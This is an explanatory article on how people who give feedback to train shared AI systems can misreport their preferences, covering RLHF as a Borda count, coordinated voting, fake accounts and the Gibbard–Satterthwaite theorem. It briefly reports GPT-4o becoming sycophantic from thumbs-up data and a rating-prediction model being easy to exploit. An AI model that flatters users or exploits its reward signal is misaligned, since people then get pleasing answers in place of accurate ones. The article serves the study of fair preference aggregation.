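# Strategic misreporting of preferences by the people who share an AI system

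## Why would anyone misreport what they want from a shared AI?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI answers its users from the same underlying model, so the same choices about how blunt to be, when to refuse a request and how to handle a political question apply to everyone, although people want different things. To make some of these choices, developers collect comparisons, ratings, votes and comments from many people and adjust the model to fit. A system whose behaviour comes from such pooled input is a shared AI, and the people whose preferences it should serve are its principals. The procedure that turns their reports into one outcome is an aggregation rule.

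Pooling people's preferences gives them a reason to misreport what they want. Someone who expects the others to pull the outcome the wrong way may exaggerate their own view to compensate. A misreport here means a report that differs from a person's true preferences and is made to change the outcome in their favour. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, call this strategic voting when it happens in elections. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the people whose judgments train AI systems. The possible effect of a misreport depends on which of four main routes it takes to the model.

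### Four feedback channels

The paid comparison is the oldest of the four in chatbot training. A language model that has only been trained to continue text does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at that stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and a stray date. A model with further training answers in one sentence and stops.

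Much of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

1. Labelers, the people who judge answers for training, see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, until the scores predict the labelers' choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

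The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a labeler picks A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If the scores are equal, the odds are even, and if A leads by one point, the labeler picks it about 73 percent of the time. This step also implicitly aggregates the labelers' preferences. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, the method assumes one true reward function behind all the choices and treats departures from it as noise, so a disagreement between two labelers looks like an error by one of them.

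Companies have recruited labelers through marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and commonly give them written guidelines. A labeler asked which answer is more helpful is therefore not quite reporting a personal wish. But a labeler who calls answers helpful because they flatter a political cause is still misreporting.

The second channel is ratings by ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its chatbot, which users gave to only about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the reaction, then trained a chat model on that prediction alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgments. In live tests, the version that weighted the predicted reaction most heavily drew 28 percent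 more Love reactions than the baseline. It had also learned to say goodbye too often, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

User ratings can influence a model even if it isn't trained on them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users before release and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used thumbs data both as an additional reward signal in training and in the tests that led it to launch the update. However, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in live use, reports that models that predict user ratings were too easy to exploit to be used directly in training, so its developers kept them as one score among several for ranking candidate answers.

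The third channel is the crowd vote. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* says that the votes set a public ranking through the Bradley–Terry formula, and that feedback on unreleased models under codenames can influence "which models move forward". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there in a single month before it released Llama 4. Voters in such a case help the developer choose among its variants, even if they don't know it.

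Developers can also train directly on Arena data. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, the company shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from zero to 70 percent, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test in the style of Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The gain may not carry over to tests unlike Arena, and some of the researchers had themselves entered models in the ranking. Still, the result is good evidence that a developer who wants to please Arena's users can learn how from their data.

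Public consultations, the fourth channel, ask people about rules or contested cases. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process that gathers principles from a chosen population and trains a model on them. In this kind of training, a model's judgments of answers against the written principles replace labelers' comparisons. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used public input less directly. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. Researchers, partly with the help of a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models toward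 the Spec and evaluates them against it. A participant in such a consultation is one of a thousand people rather than one of millions, but company staff review the results before they can affect the model.

### Five people and one dial

Suppose five people share an assistant and set its bluntness on a scale from 0 to 10. Each names a number, and the assistant uses the average. Their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each person is happier the closer the result is to their ideal.

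| What happens | Reports | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5.0 |
| The person at 8 reports 10 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.4 |
| The person at 2 then reports 0 | 0, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 5.0 |
| The people at 4 and 6 follow | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5.0 |

The first misreport brings the result closer to that person's ideal, from 3 points away to 2.6. It also moves the result further from the ideal of the person at 2, from 3 points away to 3.4, and that person can undo the damage by exaggerating the other way. By the last row, no one can gain by changing their report, because the four who exaggerate are already reporting the ends of the scale and the person at 5 has exactly what they want.

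The assistant is as blunt as it would have been if everyone had reported honestly, but the reports now describe a group split between two extremes with one moderate in the middle. A developer who used them to decide, say, whether to build two versions of the assistant would be relying on false information. The setting stayed the same only because the two sides were evenly matched and equally willing to exaggerate. If the people at 2, 4 and 5 stay honest while the person at 8 reports 10, the person at 6 can report 9 and bring the average to 6, their ideal.

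Of the two people who misreport on the blunt side, the one at 8 needs only a hunch that the average will land well below 8, but the one at 6 has to know roughly what everyone else has reported to arrive at 9. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to misreport when they don't know others' preferences, but that a designer often cannot count on people not knowing.

They give a similar case in terms of RLHF. An evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Honest scores average 5, and a score of 0 from the first evaluator brings the average down to 4, nearer to the 3 that this evaluator thinks right. (Had the rule taken the median, the middle score, the false 0 would have changed nothing.)

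### What it means for a rule to be strategyproof

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write f for the rule, t for a person's true preferences, m for any misreport, R for everyone else's reports and u for how much that person values the outcome. The rule is strategyproof if, for every person and every choice of t, m and R,

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(m, R)).

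Honesty must do at least as well as every lie, but it need not do better. Averaging the reports fails this test. If u is minus the distance between the outcome and a person's ideal, the person whose ideal is 8 gets −3 from reporting honestly and −2.6 from reporting 10.

A rule is approximately strategyproof if no one can gain more than a small stated amount, ε, by misreporting:

u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(m, R)) − ε.

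How much protection this gives depends on the size of ε. When five people's reports on a scale of 0 to 10 are averaged, the smallest ε that works is 1.6, which is too large to offer much protection. The worst case is a person whose ideal is 2 when the other four all report 0. An honest report gives an average of 0.4, while a report of 10 gives exactly 2.

Labelers in RLHF make many separate choices, with some randomness in each, rather than reporting a single number. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore state both inequalities in terms of expected value, the average over that randomness. In their model, a misreport is a policy of answering every comparison as a person with different tastes would. They also assume that labelers care about how the finished model behaves, and not about the reward model's scores in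 themselves.

Neither definition requires the outcome to be good. A rule that ignores all reports and fixes bluntness at 5 is strategyproof. The usual measure of quality is social welfare, the sum or average of all principals' utilities, and a rule can do well on strategyproofness and badly on welfare, or the reverse.

### Forms of misreporting

People can exaggerate a preference, as on the bluntness dial, only when the scale has room left at the ends. When they rank options instead, they can misreport by placing a strong rival falsely low. Suppose labelers rank three candidate answers, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. Three labelers rank them B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C, so B wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour A both move B to the bottom, below C, which nobody likes, B drops to 6 points and A wins.

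That example involves a further form, coordination. One of the two acting alone would only have produced a tie. People who plan together can work out which false reports will tip the result and share them out. (Groups that organise to report what their members really want are doing something else, often something legitimate.)

In the last form of misreporting, a person states their true preference but falsifies the number of people who hold it. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor takes part under many false identities. If the person at 8 on the bluntness dial opens two extra accounts and truthfully enters 8 in each, the average rises from 5 to about 5.9, which is higher than exaggeration raised it. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if no one can gain by using extra accounts. They remark that this property matters for votes over the internet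 but not for a faculty meeting where colleagues raise their hands. On Arena, a person doesn't need extra accounts, because the FAQ invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like.

### What does not count

It is easy to mistake honest disagreement for manipulation. The people at 2 and 8 want different assistants, so a consultation should reveal a wide spread of sincere reports.

Careless or distorted answers also differ from strategic misreporting. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists fatigue, habit and context among the reasons why choices fail to reveal preferences, and treats strategy as a separate cause. Careless answers don't always average out. The users who left hearts on farewells all pushed Meta's model the same way, and OpenAI concluded that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably helped to make GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Neither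 account suggests that users were trying to change the model when they clicked on what they liked at that moment.

A third case is sabotage by people with no stake in the outcome, which calls for different defences. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on corrupted data, where researchers typically assume that an adversary has tampered with some fraction of the samples and look for training methods that still work. Strategyproofness removes the gain from lying, so it doesn't stop a vandal, who isn't seeking that gain. Methods built for a limited share of bad data can fail when people benefit from misreporting, because nearly everyone may then have a reason to do it.

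A developer who sees a 10 on the bluntness dial cannot tell from the number alone whether it came from someone who wants a 10, someone who wants an 8, a tired labeler or a prankster.

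## Do current ways of training on many people's feedback reward misreporting?

In the bluntness dial example, averaging people's numbers rewarded exaggeration. RLHF instead pools people's choices between pairs of answers, so whether a false choice can benefit the person who makes it depends on how the reward model combines conflicting choices.

### How a reward model counts votes

In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the gap between two answers' scores affects the chance that a labeler prefers one to the other. The developer fits the reward model by looking for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. When labelers disagree, there may be no set of scores that matches their choices on every pair, so the fitted scores are a compromise.

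The compromise takes a simple form when every pair of answers comes up equally often. At the best fit, no small change to any one score improves the match. Written out, that condition says that for each answer A,

sum over all rivals X of the predicted share preferring A to X = sum over all rivals X of the actual share preferring A to X.

So the fitted scores correctly predict each answer's average win rate against its rivals, even though they can be wrong about a particular pair. A higher score always goes with a higher predicted average, so ranking the answers by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate.

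Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. It is the points rule from the earlier example of three ranked answers, in which an answer gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model's ranking matches the Borda count if the data are unlimited, the pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the model can give any answer any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. They tend to score similar answers alike, and they are trained on some pairs far more often than others. The Borda count therefore only approximates their rankings, although the learned scores followed it closely in a small simulation.

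The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose advice on how to afford college. A student who badly needs the grant can choose it in a comparison, but that choice counts no more than a mild preference would. The same researchers prove that no method can always recover the average of people's utilities from comparisons alone, so the problem isn't limited to the Bradley–Terry formula.

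What does count is how many other answers a person places between two rivals, and people can falsify that.

### Burying a rival answer

Suppose three people rank three answers A over B over C, and two people rank them B over C over A.

| Reports | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One of the three puts C over B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A and B tie |
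| Two of the three put C over B | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |

B wins the honest count, even though three of the five people prefer A to both B and C, because A's supporters all rank B second while B's supporters rank A last. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the honest comparisons gives the same winner. If C's score is set at 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55. Those scores predict that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but 40 percent do.

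The two people who misreport lie only when comparing B with C. They tell the truth in every comparison that includes A, so a developer who suspected a campaign for A and checked those comparisons would find nothing wrong. The group may not be worse off, because the majority now has its favourite. But if the points measured how much each person valued the answers, the total would have fallen from 7 to 6.

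This tactic has a larger effect when labelers rank more answers. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI has had labelers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. With nine answers, a labeler who honestly ranks A first and B second gives A one more point than B. Moving B to the bottom raises the difference to eight points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues base their claim of an incentive to misreport on voting theory, where this weakness of the Borda count was already well known. They did not look for misreporting among real labelers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), also treats training on comparisons as an implicit Borda count, and lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

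### Does it help to have one labeler per comparison?

An answer that beats every rival in a majority vote, as A does in the honest reports above, is called a Condorcet winner. The Borda count can fail to pick such an answer, which many social choice theorists regard as a serious fault. Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it has this fault. Their explanation starts from the fact that developers usually save money by having only one labeler judge each pair.

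The share of labelers who prefer one answer to the other is then either 0 or 1, and an answer's average win rate depends only on how many of its comparisons it won. An answer that won all of them gets the highest score, so the reward model picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. For data with several labelers per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority votes they win.

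In the five-person example, the Copeland rule chooses A when everyone is honest, so A's supporters have no reason to lie. The two who prefer B can't stop A from winning by lying, because they already vote against A in both its comparisons.

Having a single labeler per pair does less. Suppose a developer sends each of the three pairs to one of the five people, drawn at random each time. If everyone chooses honestly, B wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time and A wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the choices run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and all three answers get the same score. The guarantee holds for the choices in the data, which come from at most three people and often misrepresent the five. But putting C over B no longer helps A here, because it only shifts some of B's chances to C.

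Labelers can still benefit from other lies. The theorems take the reported choices as given and describe the resulting ranking, so they don't imply that honesty is a labeler's best strategy. Suppose there are five answers, A to E, and each pair has one labeler. If everyone is honest, A beats all the others, B beats all but A, C beats D and E, and D beats E. A wins with four victories to B's three. Now suppose the labeler who judges A against D and A against E likes B best and A second. By falsely choosing D and E, this person cuts A to two victories. B still has three, and no other answer has more than two, so B wins. This labeler changed the winner alone, even though the reward model picked the Condorcet winner whenever the reported choices contained one.

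### Methods that model each labeler separately

Pooling everyone's choices hides who made them. Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and combine them. Pessimistic Social Welfare selects the model behaviour with the highest average utility across labelers, using cautious estimates where the data are thin. MaxMin-RLHF selects the behaviour that gives the worst-off labeler the highest utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that neither method is strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

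Their analysis describes each answer by a list of numbers called features. Each labeler gives every feature a weight and values an answer by the weighted sum of its features. A labeler receives a fixed set of answer pairs and chooses one answer from each pair with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so enough choices reveal the weights.

Their example for Pessimistic Social Welfare has two labelers, two answers, and enough data to estimate the reported weights exactly. To make it concrete, suppose the first feature is brevity and the second is warmth. Labeler 1 cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Labeler 1 misreports by pretending to dislike warmth.

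| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Features (brevity, warmth) | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 0) |
| True value to labeler 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value to labeler 1 as reported, with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total as reported | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the method chooses a. The false report switches the choice to b, which raises labeler 1's utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and reduces labeler 2's to 0. The total true utility falls from 1 to 3/4.

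If labeler 1 were honest, they would choose at random between two equally brief answers. To fake the weight of −1 on warmth, they have to pick the colder one about 73 percent of the time when the two differ by one unit of warmth, and each of these choices looks like ordinary taste.

For MaxMin-RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same two answers but give labeler 2 the weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a is then worth 1/2 to each labeler, while b is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2. The method chooses a, because the worse-off labeler would get only 3/8 under b. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, who then seems to be the worst off, so the method switches to b. The total rises here, from 1 to 9/8, but the method was built to protect the worst-off labeler, whose value falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

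Losses can be much larger under Pessimistic Social Welfare, where Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, cause an almost complete loss of social welfare. Their construction relies on a feature that no one cares about. Suppose a hundred labelers each care about accuracy with weight 0.01, and one labeler cares about warmth with weight 1. Answer a scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for warmth and 0.995 for British spelling, which none of the labelers care about.

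When everyone reports honestly, a is worth 0.99 in total and b only 0.1, so the method chooses a. If the one labeler hides their liking for warmth and claims a weight of 1 on British spelling, b appears to be worth 0.995 and wins. That labeler gains 0.1, but the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Making b's warmth smaller, and adjusting the other numbers to match, can bring the true total after the misreport arbitrarily close to zero.

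This works only because the hundred others have such weak preferences. With a weight of 0.01 on accuracy, their choices are close to coin tosses, and one person at full strength can match all of them. If each had a weight of 0.1, a would be worth 9.9 and the false report would fail. The theorem therefore shows that the method's worst result has no lower bound, but not that one labeler in a hundred could usually do such damage.

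Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method, meaning one that removes the incentive to misreport, can fall far short of the best possible welfare. They propose an approximately strategyproof method based on medians. Others, including Sun and colleagues, have designed payments to make honesty worthwhile.

### What a labeler has to know

In the example of brevity and warmth, the method adds up the two labelers' weights and chooses the answer that scores best on the sum. Honest weights add up to (1, 1). With labeler 1's false report, they add up to (1, 0), which are labeler 1's own weights, so the method would choose labeler 1's favourite from any set of answers. More generally, a labeler's ideal misreport under such a rule is their own weights minus the sum of everyone else's, if the rule allows weights that large. The labeler has to know that sum to work out the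 misreport.

Labeler 1 can do worse by exaggerating too much than by being honest. Suppose there is a third answer with a brevity of 1/4 and a warmth of −3/4, which is long-winded and hostile. If labeler 1 reports (1, −2), the weights add up to (1, −1), and this answer beats both a and b. Labeler 1 then gets 1/4, less than the 1/2 from an honest report. Labeler 1 still has a fair margin for error, because with these three answers, any reported weight on warmth between −1/2 and −5/3 leads to the preferred answer b.

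A wrong guess can also hurt people who bury a rival in a Borda count. Suppose the three supporters of A expect B to be the threat and all report C over B, but the other two people rank C over B over A. Honest reports would have given A the win with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. After the misreports, C, the three supporters' true last choice, wins with 7 points to A's 6.

Strategyproofness has to hold whatever the others report, so a single set of reports where lying helps is enough to show that a rule fails. The counterexamples above assume that the labeler knows the others' reports. A paid labeler who sees two answers at a time, but not the other labelers' choices or the rest of the candidate answers, knows much less and may not gain on average from guessing. But members of a group who agree on their answers in advance know at least each other's reports, and voters on Arena can check its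 public ranking before they vote.

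## Can any rule for combining preferences make honesty the best strategy?

Averaging, the Borda count and the methods that model each labeler separately all reward some misreports. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a central result of social choice theory from the 1970s, shows that nearly every other rule does too when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Nine people and three policies

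Suppose nine people share an assistant and must decide how it handles questions about mixing household chemicals. It can refuse, answer with a warning, or answer without one.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | refuse | warn | answer |
| 3 | answer | warn | refuse |
| 2 | warn | answer | refuse |

Under plurality, each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. If everyone votes honestly, "refuse" gets 4 votes, "answer" gets 3 and "warn" gets 2, so the two people who voted for "warn" get the policy they like least. If they both vote for "answer" instead, it wins by 5 to 4 and they get their second choice.

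If only one of them switches, "refuse" and "answer" tie at 4. If the rule breaks this tie in favour of "answer", the first person gains by switching alone, and if it favours "refuse", the second person gains by switching once the first has. Either way, one person can gain by lying for some combination of votes by the other eight.

"Warn" looks like a natural compromise, since it beats "refuse" by 5 to 4 and "answer" by 6 to 3 in majority votes. That makes it the Condorcet winner, and the developer could adopt a rule that picks such an option whenever there is one. But suppose one of the three people who favour "answer" reports the ranking answer, refuse, warn. Now "refuse" beats "warn" by 5 to 4, "warn" beats "answer" by 6 to 3, and "answer" beats "refuse" by 5 to 4. The majorities run in a circle, and the rule needs some way to choose. Each choice gives someone a reason to lie:

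- If the rule picks "answer", the person who falsely put "warn" last has gained.
- If the rule picks "warn", consider a person whose true ranking is answer, refuse, warn. By reporting refuse, answer, warn, this person makes "refuse" beat both rivals by 5 to 4, and they prefer "refuse" to "warn".
- If the rule picks "refuse", the two people who favour "warn" can both move "answer" to the top, and it then beats both rivals by 5 to 4. If the first person's switch already changes the result, that person gains alone. If it doesn't, the second person gains alone.

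So no rule that always picks the Condorcet winner is strategyproof for nine people and three options.

### What the theorem says

The theorem covers any rule that takes each person's ranking of the outcomes and returns one outcome. If at least three outcomes can win and the rule is not a dictatorship, then for some set of rankings, one person can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting. A dictatorship is a rule that always picks the same person's favorite among the outcomes that can win. Gibbard (1973) proved the result for voting without chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

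It depends on four conditions:

- At least three outcomes can win. If there are only two, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a vote for the outcome you like less can only help it. A rule that lists ten options but always chooses between the same two also escapes the theorem.
- People may hold any ranking. None of the nine people above truly puts "warn" last, and if the developer could count on that, a median rule would make honesty the best strategy.
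- Chance plays no part. The same rankings always give the same winner, so the rule has to break ties in a fixed way and not by tossing a coin.
- There are no payments. People care only about which outcome wins, and the rule can't charge them for their influence.

Asking for scores, pairwise comparisons or written comments instead of rankings doesn't help. Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem about procedures that turn any kind of action into an outcome. If three or more outcomes are possible, and each person always has an action that is best for them whatever the others do, then one person is a dictator.

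### Why it holds

Suppose a rule is strategyproof and each of three outcomes, A, B and C, can win. The proof starts by showing that the choice between A and B can't depend on where people rank C.

When honesty is always the best strategy, the winner can't change from A to B if one person changes their ranking but keeps A and B in the same order. If it did, a person who prefers B would gain by reporting the new ranking when the old one is true, and a person who prefers A would gain by reporting the old ranking when the new one is true. The winner also can't change from A to C when someone moves C to the bottom, because a person who truly ranks C last would gain by reporting the old ranking. So if A wins, it still wins after everyone moves C to the bottom, one at a time.

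Suppose that two sets of rankings agree on who prefers A to B, but A wins under one and B under the other. Moving C to the bottom of every ranking makes the two sets identical, so the same rankings would have two winners, which is impossible.

The rule must therefore decide between each pair of outcomes separately, based only on how people rank that pair. The overall winner must beat both other outcomes in these pairwise decisions, so the decisions can never form a cycle as the majorities did above.

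The last step is to show that only a dictator can guarantee this. Take the smallest group that can secure a verdict for some pair, say A over B, when everyone else disagrees. Suppose it has more than one member, and people rank the outcomes as follows:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One member of the group | A, B, C |
| The other members | C, A, B |
| Everyone outside the group | B, C, A |

A beats B, because the whole group prefers it. B beats C, because only the group's other members prefer C to B, and they are too few to secure a verdict against everyone else. To avoid a circle, A has to beat C. But only one person prefers A to C, so that person can secure a verdict alone. The smallest group must therefore be a single person, and similar arguments extend that person's power to every pair. This step is essentially Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, an earlier result about combining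 rankings.

### Rules that use chance

A rule can also turn people's rankings into a lottery over the outcomes. Such a rule is strategyproof if no one can raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities lie behind it. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every such strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that each either let only one person affect the outcome or always choose between the same two outcomes.

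For example, the nine people could draw two of the three policies at random and hold a majority vote between them. Honesty is then the best strategy, because the result depends only on which of the two drawn policies each person says they prefer. "Warn" wins whenever it is drawn, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning, and "answer" has the remaining one-third chance.

The drawback is that this rule sometimes picks a policy even when everyone prefers another. If all nine people ranked the policies warn, answer, refuse, the draw would still leave out "warn" a third of the time, and "answer" would win. Gibbard showed that the only strategyproof rules that never do this are lotteries over dictators. A random dictatorship, in which each person has an equal chance of being the dictator, would give "refuse" a four-in-nine chance of winning in the earlier example.

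### From voting to RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these theorems to RLHF. They prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof method has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k. Suboptimality is the difference between the highest average utility that any model could give the labelers and the average utility that the method's model gives them. In the proof, each labeler's favourite answer is worth 1, so the method achieves at most 1/k of the best welfare in the worst case, or a ninth with nine labelers. More data wouldn't help, since the bound holds even when the method learns everyone's reported preferences exactly.

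The proof turns an RLHF method into a voting rule:

1. Start with a vote among at least four outcomes. Give the RLHF method one prompt, with one possible answer for each outcome.
2. Give every answer a feature of its own, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking.
3. Translate each voter's ranking into weights. With four answers, these could be 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0, from first place to last.
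4. Run the method on these weights and declare its chosen answer the winner of the vote.

If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, a labeler could gain by reporting the matching false weights. So if the RLHF method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the method must either follow one labeler or choose from at most two answers.

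Suppose the method follows the first of nine labelers, who ranks A first and B second, while the other eight rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth 1 to the first labeler and 0 to the others, an average of about 0.11. B is worth 0.99 to the first labeler and 1 to the others, an average of about 0.999. Now suppose the method only ever chooses between C and D, and everyone ranks both below A and B. The average is then at most 0.01, even if A is everyone's favourite and worth 1 to each of them. As the value of a labeler's second choice rises from 0.99 toward 1 and that of the third choice falls from 0.01 toward 0, the loss in average value approaches 8/9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

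For rules that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which each labeler has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, worth almost 1 to everyone. With nine labelers, a lottery over the favourites gives an average value of about 1/9, far below that of the shared second choice. Many different answers could be the shared second choice, so rules that only choose between two outcomes can't cover them all.

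This part of the proof is less secure because it treats every one-person rule as a dictatorship, while Gibbard's theorem allows other one-person rules. For example, a method could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin between that labeler's top two answers. Nobody would gain by lying, and the shared second choice would come up half the time, for an average of about 0.55. If each labeler had two private favourites above the shared answer, the average would drop to about 1/9. The bound may therefore hold for all methods that use chance, but the proof needs a further argument to show this. The proof also checks only one set of weights for each ranking, while Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be the best strategy for every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

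The theorems also assume a wider range of preferences than people may have about an assistant that answers many separate questions. Ten questions with two possible answers each give 1,024 patterns of behaviour. If people could rank these patterns in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply. But if the value a person places on one answer doesn't depend on the others, a majority vote on each question is strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for people whose utilities are weighted sums of features.

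They also show that RLHF on pooled comparisons can become strategyproof, but the questions in training must match those in use, and labelers must choose without any randomness. On average, the model then serves each labeler as well as a system that answers every question by picking a labeler at random and following their choice. This is consistent with the examples of burying a rival under the Borda count, because there the developer picks the highest-scoring of several answers, while here the assistant chooses between two answers at random, with odds set by their scores. Labelers whose honest choices are somewhat random can still gain by choosing more consistently than they honestly would.

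Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much welfare is lost by requiring strategyproofness, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. A random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare on these four datasets. It can lose almost all of it when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, but the datasets didn't have that pattern.

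Designers can also accept some incentive to misreport. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that isn't strategyproof but limits how much groups can gain in equilibrium, where each group responds as well as it can to the others. The analysis assumes that a group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer. If so, the group does best to name its true favourite, but it may still misreport the rest of its ranking.

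### How often can one person gain?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that someone can gain by lying for at least one set of rankings. If such cases were rare enough, a developer could ignore them.

In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) put a lower limit on how often a person can gain by misreporting. They assume that each person's true ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. A randomly chosen person then reports another random ranking instead of their own. The chance that this person gains is at least Cε⁶/n, where n is the number of people and C is a fixed positive number. The quantity ε measures how far the rule is from the theorem's exceptions, which are dictatorships and rules with only two possible winners. Turning the rule into one of these would require changing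 the result for at least a share ε of all sets of rankings. Their proof gives an extremely small value for C.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended the result to any number of outcomes from three upwards. With q outcomes, and ε now measuring the distance from the nearest strategyproof rule, the share of sets of rankings in which someone can gain is at least

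ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ q¹⁶⁶).

For nine people and three outcomes, the minimum share of cases this guarantees is less than one in 10¹⁸². Mossel and Rácz say that their limit is not tight, and a direct count for plurality confirms it. If ties go to whichever option comes first on a fixed list, one of the nine people can gain by lying in about 28 percent of all possible sets of rankings. The formula is useful because the limit shrinks polynomially, not exponentially, as the numbers of people and outcomes grow.

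Opportunities for one person to gain by misreporting become rarer in large groups. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the share of cases in which any single voter can gain is at most a constant times 1/√n, or roughly one case in a thousand for a million voters. A group voting together can overcome larger margins than one voter can.

These figures all depend on the assumption that people's rankings are random and independent. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such limit can hold for every distribution of rankings, because people's actual preferences might always fall among the cases where lying doesn't help. A developer therefore can't use the theorems to estimate how often real labelers have a chance to gain by lying, or how many would take it.

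They also do not show that manipulation is harmful. When the two people in the plurality example voted for "answer", they replaced a policy that five of the nine people ranked last, which left those five better off and the other four worse off. Whether the group lost overall depends on how strongly each person preferred one policy to the other.

### Is a profitable lie too hard to find?

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule could be safe from manipulation in practice if finding a useful lie took too much computation. They constructed a rule for which this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Bartholdi and James Orlin later showed the same for the single transferable vote, a method that eliminates the weakest candidates in turn and transfers their votes.

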